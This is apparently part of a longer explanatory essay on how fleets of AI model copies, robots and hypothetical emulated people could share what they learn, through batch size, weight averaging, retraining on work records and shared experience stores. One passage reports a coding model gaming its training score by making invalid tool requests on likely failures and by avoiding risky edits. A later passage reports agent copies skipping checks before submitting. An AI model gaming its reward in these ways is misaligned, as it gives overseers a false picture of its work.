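### How many copies are worth averaging

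A thousand copies don't learn a thousand times as fast as one, even if they share after every step. In the digit experiments, training copies on all 100 phones in each round instead of one made learning about three times as fast when the data were well mixed (16 rounds instead of 50), and about ten times as fast when most phones had examples of only two digits (97 rounds instead of 956).

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why the returns diminish. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient over all possible examples, much as an opinion poll estimates what a country thinks. Polling a hundred people instead of ten makes the estimate much less noisy, but polling ten million instead of one million barely improves it. Likewise, a very large batch already gives nearly the right direction for the next step, so doubling it won't make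 that step much more useful.

Their model relates the batch size *B* to the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* that training needs to reach a given level of performance:

S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the smallest possible number of training steps, and E_min is the smallest possible number of training examples. Training approaches S_min with very large batches and E_min with very small ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min.

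| Batch size | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of B_crit | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 × S_min | 101 × E_min |

Suppose the critical batch for tax work is 10,000 cases and each copy supplies 100 cases per step. A hundred copies then fill a critical batch. A thousand copies would need 45% fewer steps than a hundred, but would have to process 5.5 times as many cases.

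This limits how fast a fleet can learn, but the fleet's total knowledge can still grow. A thousand copies will encounter about ten times as many unusual leases as a hundred. A developer who has saved the cases can train on them in smaller batches over more steps, instead of averaging them all into one step.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch varies from task to task, from 20 for a network that compresses small images of house numbers to more than 10 million for a team of agents playing the video game Dota 2. It also typically grew at least tenfold during training. Early on, nearly every example pushes the weights in the same general direction, so a few are enough. Later, the remaining patterns are subtler, and it takes many examples to distinguish them from chance. Extra copies should therefore help an experienced accountant more than a beginner.

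McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to predict the critical batch with little compute, using the "gradient noise scale". Its simple form is the variance of the gradients from individual examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It is large when the gradients differ a lot between examples relative to the direction they share. In their experiments, it usually predicted the critical batch to within about a factor of ten.

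That prediction has not held up well for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the prediction's derivation assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one language model developers normally use. They measured the limit directly on two open models, with about one billion and seven billion weights. They started short training runs from saved points in each model's training, using larger and larger batches, and looked for the largest batch size that did no noticeable harm. The noise scale had underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude.

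In both models, the critical batch began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens (words or parts of words). Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, increasing the batch as the critical batch grew. This run reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. If one copy of the accountant produced 100,000 tokens of work records a day, about 170 copies would fill a 17-million-token batch every day. However, the critical batch for work records might differ from that for the general text in these experiments.

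More data also raises the limit. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens *D*, and quotes an earlier fit of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. By that formula, a thousand times as much data raises the critical batch size about 26-fold. More copies can then do part of the extra work, but training still takes longer because the number of steps at that batch size rises about 39-fold.

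The formula is only a rough guide. It gives a critical batch of about 1.2 million tokens for training on 10.4 billion tokens. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses a different training method, found that increasing the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens barely changed the best loss on that amount of data. Researchers also define the critical batch differently. In the 2018 model, training at the critical batch already takes twice the minimum data, whereas others use the term for the largest batch that does no noticeable harm.

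The 2018 equations are still in use. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) fits them to models that predict what users will do next. It finds a critical batch of about 570 for overall loss, but only a third of that for measures that reward ranking the best item first. A fleet could therefore be too large to improve efficiently at one part of its job while still gaining at another. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) corrects the equations for small batches. They imply that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data, but the paper proposes a law in which the best batch can be larger than a single example.

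The most relevant recent evidence about working copies comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and trains on scores for its attempts. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, at first, doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of training steps needed. With eight attempts at each prompt, the reduction had begun to shrink by 2,048 prompts per step, or about 16,000 attempts. A thousand copies would reach that batch size with 16 attempts each.

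### When finished models can be averaged

A developer may want to combine several finished models by averaging their weights, without further training. This usually fails if the models began from different random weights, because the units inside a network have no fixed order. One network may use its seventh unit to detect a loop in a handwritten digit, while another uses its ninetieth. Averaging mixes the first network's loop detector with whatever the second network's seventh unit does. Even two networks that behave identically can produce a useless average if their units are in a different order.

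McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged network performed very badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did considerably better on the full set of training images than either network alone.

They checked blends all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, including the midpoint. Researchers later called it "linear mode connectivity" when the loss stays low along the whole line. By 2020, researchers had found that two networks often have this property if they share only the early part of their training and then see the data in different orders.

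Models fine-tuned from one large pretrained model share far more than that. In 2022, researchers averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same image model and called the result a model soup. It was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more compute to run than one model. The versions had all learned the same task with different training settings, so there was nothing only a few of them had learned that averaging could dilute.

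Task arithmetic, which dates from about the same time, combines models fine-tuned on different tasks. It subtracts the template's weights *w* from those of each fine-tuned model to get the changes *a* and *b*, and then builds a model with weights *w* + λ(*a* + *b*). The developer chooses λ by testing. For two models, λ = 1 adds both changes in full, and λ = ½ averages the two models' weights. The combined model can often do both tasks, though usually a little less well than the model fine-tuned for each.

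A shared start is less useful once the models have moved far apart. Small changes to a network have nearly additive effects, so the combined model behaves roughly like the template with both lessons added. Larger changes interfere with each other. As a first approximation, doubling both *a* and *b* doubles the effect of each lesson but quadruples the interference between them. This is one reason to combine copies often, before their changes grow large.

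The changes also have to be compatible. If two copies learned opposite lessons, no value of λ will preserve both. A developer usually can't predict whether two sets of changes will conflict, but can build the combined model in minutes and test it on both tasks.

### Whether ems meet these conditions

Hinton, by contrast, describes brains as analog hardware that learns to use its own physical quirks, so that what a brain knows dies with it. Another brain can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the first, which he calls "a slow and painful process". In *Hinton* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer known as the gears to ascension responds to Hinton's conclusion that nobody could upload such a brain exactly. The writer argues that an inexact copy could be trained to imitate the original and might end up close enough.

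The dispute is about making the first em. Whoever is right, copies of that em would share a starting point, so the mismatch that ruins the average of two unrelated networks wouldn't prevent them from being merged.

If brains behave like artificial networks in this respect, the sum *w* + *a* + *b* might preserve what two copies of an accountant had each learned since separating this morning, but it would probably fail for copies that had worked apart for 20 years. Brains might, however, tolerate much larger or much smaller changes than networks do.

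Averaging gradients would be harder to carry over to ems, because it requires every copy to follow a known learning rule towards the same measurable goal, and nobody knows what rule would play this role in a human brain. Repairing a diluted lesson through repeated rounds would also be a burden, since the em who had learned about leases would have to go through the lesson again after every merge.

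Testing a blend of two emulated people would also take much longer than testing a blend of two digit networks. McMahan and colleagues could try 50 blends of two digit networks by running each one on a set of images. To do the same with two copies of an emulated accountant, an owner would have to start up 50 people and watch each of them, perhaps for months.

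## Retraining one model on the recorded work of many copies

A developer can also pool what copies have learned without combining any weights, by regularly retraining one model on records of their work. Each round has seven steps, any of which can go wrong: recording the work, selecting usable episodes, judging how they turned out, turning them into training targets, updating the weights, testing for lost abilities and redeploying the model.

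*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes running this loop on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. All the robots in a fleet used one policy, a neural network that takes camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of arm movements. The team trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, handling a phone charger, assembling a stool, and packing a phone into its box with its accessories.

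People first taught each policy by demonstrating the task and by taking over when a robot was going wrong. After that, operators gave no more demonstrations or corrections. They marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The team kept the earlier human demonstrations out of the pool, so from then on the policies imitated only the robots' own work.

### Recording the work

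On the day of the 96-robot run, the fleet operated from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch, and recorded 9,834 attempts at packing a phone. A typical attempt's record takes up 1.58 gigabytes, about 50,000 times as much as the accountant's record of the van lease.

A fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to faults. A crash can also corrupt records as well as cut them short. If the program controlling a robot crashes while waiting for its next movement, that movement may reach the replacement program late, when the robot is in a different position. If the new program stored it, the record would pair the movement with the wrong camera images, without any error message. Yu and colleagues prevented this by attaching the program's identity to every message and discarding messages meant for the crashed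 program.

Robots also work at different speeds. When the team replayed the day's timings under a rule that every robot must finish an attempt before the policy can update, the fleet collected only a third as many attempts.

Records of office work often stop before anyone knows the outcome. The log of the van lease contains everything the copy read and wrote, but the reviewer's correction may be in an email that nobody attached.

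### Selecting and judging episodes

Outside the lunch break, the 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators had to label one about every 2.5 seconds. The fleet could not have learned without the operators, though they didn't need to know how to pack a phone by remote control.

Some robots succeeded in most of their attempts that day, while others failed in most of theirs. If the developer kept only the successes, the collection would have the fewest examples from the situations where the policy most needed improvement.

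Software companies can use their customers' responses to judge a model's work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's description of the method by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two cases in which the model learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. An online course from Daily Dose of DS dates the description to March 2026.

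The first was a mistake in choosing which attempts to train on. Cursor discarded any attempt in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid requests as failures.

The other mistake was in the scoring. Part of the score depended on the code that Composer edited, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the score. An accounting firm could make a similar mistake by dropping unfinished tax returns from its records, since a model trained on the rest would not be penalized for leaving hard returns unfinished.

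### How a failure selects other robots' successes

A label of "failure" doesn't show which movement was wrong or what the robot should have done instead. To find out, Yu and colleagues look at attempts by other robots that reached a similar point and succeeded.

When an attempt fails, their system takes a clip of up to three seconds from near its end, leaving out the last third of a second because the task may already have gone wrong by then. It compares this clip with every stored success and finds the best-matching stretch of each, judging by camera images and joint positions. It allows for successes in which the robot moved more slowly, down to half the speed. It keeps the ten closest matches and extends each by a second at both ends. From then on, the model trains on these stretches more often, and it is never trained to imitate the failed movements.

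For example, one robot may drop the charger while passing it from its left gripper to its right. The search would probably find other robots holding a charger in nearly the same position just before a successful handover. The policy would then get extra training on that handover, rather than on placing the manual, which it may already do well.

Each stored sequence of movements has a priority *w*, and training selects sequences in proportion to their priorities. After each failure that finds a match, the system updates every priority:

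w_new = 0.88 × w_old + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If one retrieval covers it completely, its priority rises to 1.44, while the priority of a similar sequence outside the retrieved stretches falls to 0.44. Training then selects the retrieved sequence about 3.3 times as often. If the robots stop failing at that point, the extra weight halves over the next five or six retrievals.

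The team also gives a mathematical argument for the method. The direction in weight space that raises the policy's success rate fastest is the same as the direction that makes its own successful attempts more likely. A small enough training step that imitates those successes should therefore raise the success rate. To see where imitation helps most, they model a task as a series of stages that the policy learns independently. The improvement from one training example is proportional to the square of its stage's failure rate, so an example from a stage that fails 20% of the time adds 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time.

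Retrieval mattered even more in practice than this argument implies. The phone-packing policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials before the robots started learning from their own work. Its success rate fell to 64.2% when 16 robots imitated all their stored successes equally, but rose to 86.7% with retrieval. The proof covers one small step on successes from the current policy, while the real run took many steps and included successes from earlier versions. Retrieval without the extra second at each end reached only 57.5%.

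### Results on five tasks

Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. With the largest fleet for each task, the policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials. The team also tested two alternatives that started from the same policies and used human corrections. In one, a single robot learned by reinforcement learning. The other used one round of training on stored data from several robots.

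| Task | Robots pooling | Starting policy | Single robot | Stored fleet data | Pooled experience | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charger | 16 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 32 | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

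Pooled experience gave the best results on every task, though on the flower task it produced only one more success in 120 trials than the starting policy. The phone-packing policy did far better than the average person operating a robot remotely. But the six operators ranged from 5 successes in 20 to 19 in 20, so the policy was only slightly ahead of the best operator.

The comparison with the other training methods is less even than it looks in the table. For phone packing, the single robot learned from about 40 attempts and the stored data contained about 1,400, while the 96-robot fleet recorded nearly 10,000. The method that used stored data also normally runs for several rounds. A fleet of 16 robots reached 86.7%, barely above the single robot's 85.0%, though it would have made about 1,600 attempts at the larger fleet's rate per robot. This suggests that a few attempts with skilled human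 corrections can teach a robot about as much as many attempts without them. Pooling is therefore more attractive when there are many robots and few skilled operators.

The phone-packing results improved with every increase in fleet size:

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, however, the policy ended up worse than the 79.2% it started with. The smallest fleet tested did worse than the starting policy on all five tasks. The differences on flowers and T-shirts were only two or three trials, but with two robots learning to handle the charger, the policy fell from 60% to 40%. The team suggests this may be because a small fleet collects too few successes to match the range of its failures.

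Larger fleets also collected more data, because each robot worked for the same length of time. Ninety-six robots supplied about six times as many attempts as 16, and more variety in hardware and surroundings. The study didn't run 16 robots for six times as long, so its results can't separate the value of variety from the value of more data.

Results from an earlier stage of the study hint that varied experience matters. When a single robot learned stool assembly from human corrections, success on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The policy may have become too closely fitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Success reached 80% with four robots but fell back to 63.3% with 16, perhaps because the operators couldn't supervise so many robots well.

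### Learning from failed attempts directly

The retrieval method uses failures only to choose which successes to imitate. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also train on the failures. Their 16 robots shared one policy for eight tasks: four grocery-restocking tasks, brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

Alongside the policy, they trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how likely an attempt was to succeed after a given movement. When an attempt fails, the critic's estimates fall for the movements that led to the failure. Training then shifts the policy towards movements with higher estimates. This lets the policy learn from an attempt that began well and ended badly, without imitating all of it.

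A single estimate for each situation can hide rare successes. If a way of pouring tea usually fails but sometimes works very well, its estimate may be mediocre. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated a range of outcomes and trained towards a point within it, choosing a less optimistic point when the critic was less certain. This raised the average score on the four long tasks from 0.78 to 0.91.

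Each run lasted four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of new experience to the older data used to train the shared policy. People could still take over during an attempt. The average score across all eight tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The same method had already reached 0.88 using stored data, before the fleet began work. The fleet's new experience therefore accounts for 7 of the 19 points gained overall, and about half the gain on the long tasks. These scores are not quite success rates, because a step completed after a second try earned half marks on the long tasks.

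### Turning records into lessons

Language models often get only written feedback, such as an error message or a complaint. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for learning from such feedback. In the first stage, a model reads records of past attempts one at a time and adds general lessons to a list. The second stage trains those lessons into the model's weights.

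This training is a form of distillation in which the teacher and the student start as the same model. The teacher has the lessons in its context and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training moves the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. For one answer of *n* tokens, the loss is:

L = (1/n) Σ_t KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) )

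Here *x* is the situation, *e* is the list of lessons, and y_<t is the part of the student's answer before token *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match, so a student with zero loss behaves the same without the lessons as the teacher does with them. The developer needs the records for this training but not access to the customer's systems.

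The team tested the method on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target.

| Game and model size | Experience used | Success with experience in context | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | None | 7.5% | – |
| | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
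| | Extracted lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | None | 7.3% | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on the raw records achieved almost nothing, so a developer may gain little by saving everything and training on it directly. Lessons from the model's own attempts were also more useful than lessons from a larger model, perhaps because the larger model used strategies that the smaller one couldn't follow. This is encouraging for pooling among copies, which all have the same abilities.

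The improved model can then play again and produce better records for the next round. Dong and colleagues found further gains in later rounds, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's answers were about 70% of their original length. But these were small models playing very simple games, and even the best success rate in the table is below one in three.

Retraining can also target one bad habit. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes a coding agent that tended to keep exploring instead of submitting its work. Denton's company, Applied Compute, trained it on old records with added hints that its time was running out. The share of tasks on which it submitted an answer rose from about 22% to 60%, while the share on which its code passed the tests stayed about the same.

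### Updating the weights from ageing records

A developer would like to train on each record several times, because real work can't easily be repeated. A client won't keep bringing back the same lease so that the model can try different answers. But a record describes what an earlier version did, and after many updates the current version might act quite differently.

Fallah and colleagues measured this problem with CLaaS, their system for training agents while they are in use. They gave a model with 8 billion weights 100 scenarios in which it had to follow several rules while a second model, which adapted as the first improved, tried to make it break them. With one training method, keeping records for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. Another method, which distilled written feedback into the weights, could still use records that were 50 updates old.

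That second method also gave the best results. After training, the model followed its rules in 75.2% of cases, compared with 27.2% before training and 24.1% when it was only given the past examples in context. Two other training methods reached 43.9% and 49.0%. The amount of forgetting also depended on the method. With the best one, the model lost 4.2 percentage points on earlier scenarios as training went on, compared with 8.3 with one of the other training methods and 8.9 with examples in context.

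### Testing for lost abilities

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on leases may change weights that also help the accountant with trusts, and if the new data include no work on trusts, nothing in the training corrects those changes.

An average score can hide this. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly both before and after an update may have answered the same 800 each time, or it may have lost 50 correct answers and gained 50 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Further training on text from one field caused moderate forgetting. Training a base model on example answers or by reinforcement learning caused low to moderate forgetting, often with larger gains in mathematics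 and logic. Merging models did not reliably reduce the losses.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old material into the new training data. A small share of old material can help considerably, but it needs to cover a wide range. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that had learned facts about many people forgot noticeably less with replay of one biography of each person than with replay of two biographies of half the people, although the total amount was the same.

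The more of its training a model spends replaying old material, the less it adapts to new material. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that replays most from the subjects the model is currently forgetting. Compared with a fixed 10% share of replay on legal text, it reduced the average loss on old tasks from 6.7 points to 4.9, with the same progress on the new material.

Mixing in a modest amount of old material can even speed up new learning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the best proportion of replayed data made instruction training as effective as using 1.87 times as much data. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and only 1.09 for code.

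The developer of a later version may no longer have the old data or permission to use them, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that samples generated by a model can replace the original training text. In a small demonstration, these samples eliminated forgetting. Forgetting still depended on the size of the model, the amount of new data and the learning rate.

A popular way to limit forgetting is to leave the main weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In the same paper's comparison, models trained this way learned less and forgot more than models given ordinary fine-tuning. But Fallah and colleagues, who trained an adapter, cite earlier work that found adapters reduced forgetting. A developer therefore has to test for lost abilities whichever method it uses.

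The robot studies provide little evidence about forgetting. Yu and colleagues tested each policy only on its own task, so their results wouldn't show whether a phone-packing policy had become worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues protected some general abilities during fleet learning by freezing the part of the policy that interprets images and language.

### Redeploying the new version

Updating too often can be as harmful as updating too rarely. In the phone-packing experiment with 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got their highest success rate, 86.7%, by sending the robots a new policy every 500 training steps. The rate fell to 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps, perhaps because the robots were collecting experience with an outdated policy, and to 75.0% with updates every 100 steps, which may have left too little experience from each version.

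Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In that time, according to Jackson and colleagues, it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version only if the tests show no significant loss of ability. Because releases are so frequent, nearly all the records come from the version being trained.

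The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the updated versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the company's post gives neither error ranges nor the number of updates behind them. But they were measured in real customers' use, and with several updates a day, small gains could add up if they continued.

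Few businesses work this way yet. Denton describes a range of approaches, from training a model once on a batch of old records, to training it on daily batches, to updating it continuously as it serves customers. Many of the businesses he describes still train only on a one-off batch.

In some kinds of work, feedback arrives too slowly for a five-hour loop. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but an accountant may not learn that a tax return was wrong until an audit two years later. Running more copies would produce more audit results, but each would still take two years to arrive.

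### Loss of plasticity

Repeated retraining can also cause what researchers call loss of plasticity, where a network needs more training to learn any unfamiliar subject. This differs from forgetting, because a model that has forgotten how to handle trusts may relearn the subject quickly.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn. They used five billion tokens of each language before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell. They then deleted the copy and continued training the original.

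Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights declined after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to get worse. The researchers fitted the start of the decline to a formula:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

*P* is the number of weights, and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. By this formula, a model with ten times as many weights begins to decline after about 6.7 times as many tokens. A model with a billion weights would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion.

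For many fleets this limit is distant. A thousand accountants who each produced 100,000 tokens of records a day would take 49 years to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. A coding service that trained on five billion tokens every five hours would reach that total in 75 days. Both figures are for a model with only a billion weights and don't account for the plasticity it lost in its original training. They also depend on the assumption that learning from work records reduces a network's plasticity at the same rate as learning languages, which nobody has established.

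The decline also appeared when three of the smaller models were trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of subject aren't the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found changes inside the networks that might help explain it. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But no single change explained the decline in every model. Possible remedies include limiting the growth of the weights and resetting inactive units.

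The effect was small, and leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. Still, it resembles the inflexibility that Hanson expects in experienced ems, although there is a simple way to undo much of it in AI models.

### Starting again from an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. When a model has become hard to teach, its developer can take a checkpoint from before the decline and train it on the accumulated records. The new model gets the old one's experience without its long history of updates. An em's owner has no quick way to transfer an older em's experience to a younger template.

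Yu and colleagues used a version of this procedure. For each task, the training runs for every fleet size started from the same checkpoint, so the 96-robot policy didn't build on the 64-robot policy or inherit any damage from it. Each run took seven or eight hours. When a small fleet made a policy worse, the researchers still had the original checkpoint.

Retraining from an earlier checkpoint takes more computing than continuing from the latest weights. Suppose a firm collects the same amount of work each month and releases a new model every month for a year. If it always continues from the latest weights, it trains on 12 months' worth of records in total. If it returns to the same checkpoint each time and trains on everything collected so far, it trains on 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months' worth, 6.5 times as much. It could also continue all year and retrain from the checkpoint once at the end,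 for a total of 24 months' worth.

The firm also has to keep the records and the right to use them, and each restarted model needs a full set of tests. Some old records will be poor training data by then. If the copies took two hours over the lease rule in January and five minutes in June, the January records contain many steps that a new model shouldn't imitate. Extracting the lessons again, or keeping only the best examples, would help but take more work.

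A checkpoint saved at the end of a model's original training may already have lost some plasticity, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the decline in ordinary mixed training. Starting from an earlier checkpoint might also help the model learn a specialist subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models trained on a field's data early kept an advantage over models trained on it only later, and that no amount of replay in the later training removed that advantage. A developer who wanted this advantage for tax law would have to repeat much of the model's original training, at great expense.

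## Sharing written experience while the weights stay fixed

A fleet can also share lessons without retraining by using an experience store, a shared collection of notes, examples or procedures that copies can read. When a copy finishes a task, it adds an entry about what it learned. When another copy gets a similar task, it searches the store, puts the best matches in its context and acts on them. A lesson can be available to the whole fleet within minutes, but a copy has to find and read it again in every session that needs it.

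### What goes into a store

The simplest entry is a raw record of the work. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) stores robots' past attempts step by step. At each moment, the system looks for a past step with a similar instruction and camera image, and retrieves the movement the robot made then. A small network, trained beforehand, uses that movement to adjust the robot's next one. Once the robot is in service, the store grows but no weights change.

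A raw record keeps details that nobody thought to mention, but it is long, and each reader has to work out the lesson again. A distilled instruction is much shorter. For the delivery vans, it might be one sentence telling the accountant to treat such leases as purchases.

A copy can also save an executable skill, such as a program that reads a lease and classifies it. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes agents that store their experience as code, because free-form notes go out of date, repeat or contradict one another, and are hard to audit in large numbers. A developer can test a program before other copies use it. But someone has to state the procedure exactly, which is easier for applying a tax rule than for judging whether a client is hiding something.

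Every kind of store needs maintenance. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that agents perform worse when a store grows without limit, because errors spread through it. A copy that follows a wrong note may well write another note with the same error.

### Ninety-seven banking tasks

*Learning on the Job* tested distilled instructions on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the store they tested. In each task, one language model played a customer and another played the bank's agent. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and update the bank's records, and it succeeded only if the final records were correct. Agents without a store could search the same documents, so any improvement came from the store.

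Each agent went through all the tasks four times. After each conversation, it wrote a rule for what to do when a customer behaved in a certain way. One version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Another version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, much as the accountant received the reviewer's correction.

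| Model | Experience store | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5's finished store | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| | Mistral Large's finished store | 31.4% | 46 |

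The averages for agents building their own stores include the first pass, when the agents had no rule for the task they were attempting. By the fourth pass, with corrections, Mistral solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet solved 48.

Each model also improved by reading the other's store. A firm that replaces its model could give the new one the old store immediately. It couldn't transfer weight changes this way between models with different architectures, so it would have to train the new model on the old records.

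On the first pass through the tasks, agents working on later tasks could read rules from earlier ones, but they did about as well as agents with no store. The rules helped when the same situation came up again, but apparently not otherwise. This limits a fleet less than a single worker, because a thousand accountants will need the same rule much more often than one will.

Mistral never solved 65 of the tasks with corrections, even though it received the right actions after every failure and had to write them down. The share of tasks it solved all four times was 3.1% with either verdicts or corrections. That measure can't show much learning because it excludes any task the agent fails at first. A better measure is how often Mistral solved a task again the next time, which was 88% with verdicts but only 65% with corrections. Corrections may have let Mistral solve tasks that it could manage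 only some of the time.

Rules can also cause errors when a new situation merely resembles an old one. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral had solved without a store, it solved 10 with stored corrections, though the researchers attribute a loss of this size to chance. The feedback in the experiment was always right, but a firm whose reviewers sometimes make mistakes would store some of those mistakes.

### Context, weights, or both

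*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared retained experience with weight updates on the same 109 tasks, using a model with nine billion weights. The tasks were set in four environments and involved repairing a code library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing database queries. Tasks in the same environment had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

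Sixteen copies with the same weights and the same retained experience attempted each task at once. The researchers scored these attempts before using any of them for learning. They then added selected attempts to the context, trained the weights on the attempts, or did both, before the copies moved on. The context held raw records rather than distilled notes.

The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average. The table gives success rates for the context policy that did best overall, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

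| Environment | No learning | Context only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repairs | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory measurements | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Database repairs | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Context gave the largest gain on its own. The researchers tried four policies for choosing which attempts to keep, and even the worst raised the mean to 43.5%. Adding GRPO raised the mean by 1.1 to 6.3 percentage points under all four policies, though it didn't help in every environment. Adding a form of self-distillation instead of GRPO raised the mean under two policies and lowered it under the other two.

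Retained experience saved the copies from looking things up again. In the file-management tasks, they soon almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation and still succeeded more often. But they also skipped checks that they needed to make afresh each time. On the last database task in one run, all 16 copies with retained experience submitted an answer without running a single query, while every copy without it ran one first. (No copy in either group passed that task, so the example shows the habit but not its cost.)

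The drawback is easier to see in a task about splitting an electricity bill. One copy with retained experience correctly read a bill of $119 and found the three roommates, but asked each for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and submitted without rechecking. Only one of the 16 copies read its payment requests back, and 10 passed. With GRPO added, seven read them back and all 16 passed. GRPO also largely restored the missing database queries without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes.

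An AI accountant with a note about van leases could go wrong in the same way. The note saves it two hours of reading the official guidance, which is the same for every client. It still has to read this client's lease, but it may skip that after seeing a record of a colleague who finished in five minutes.

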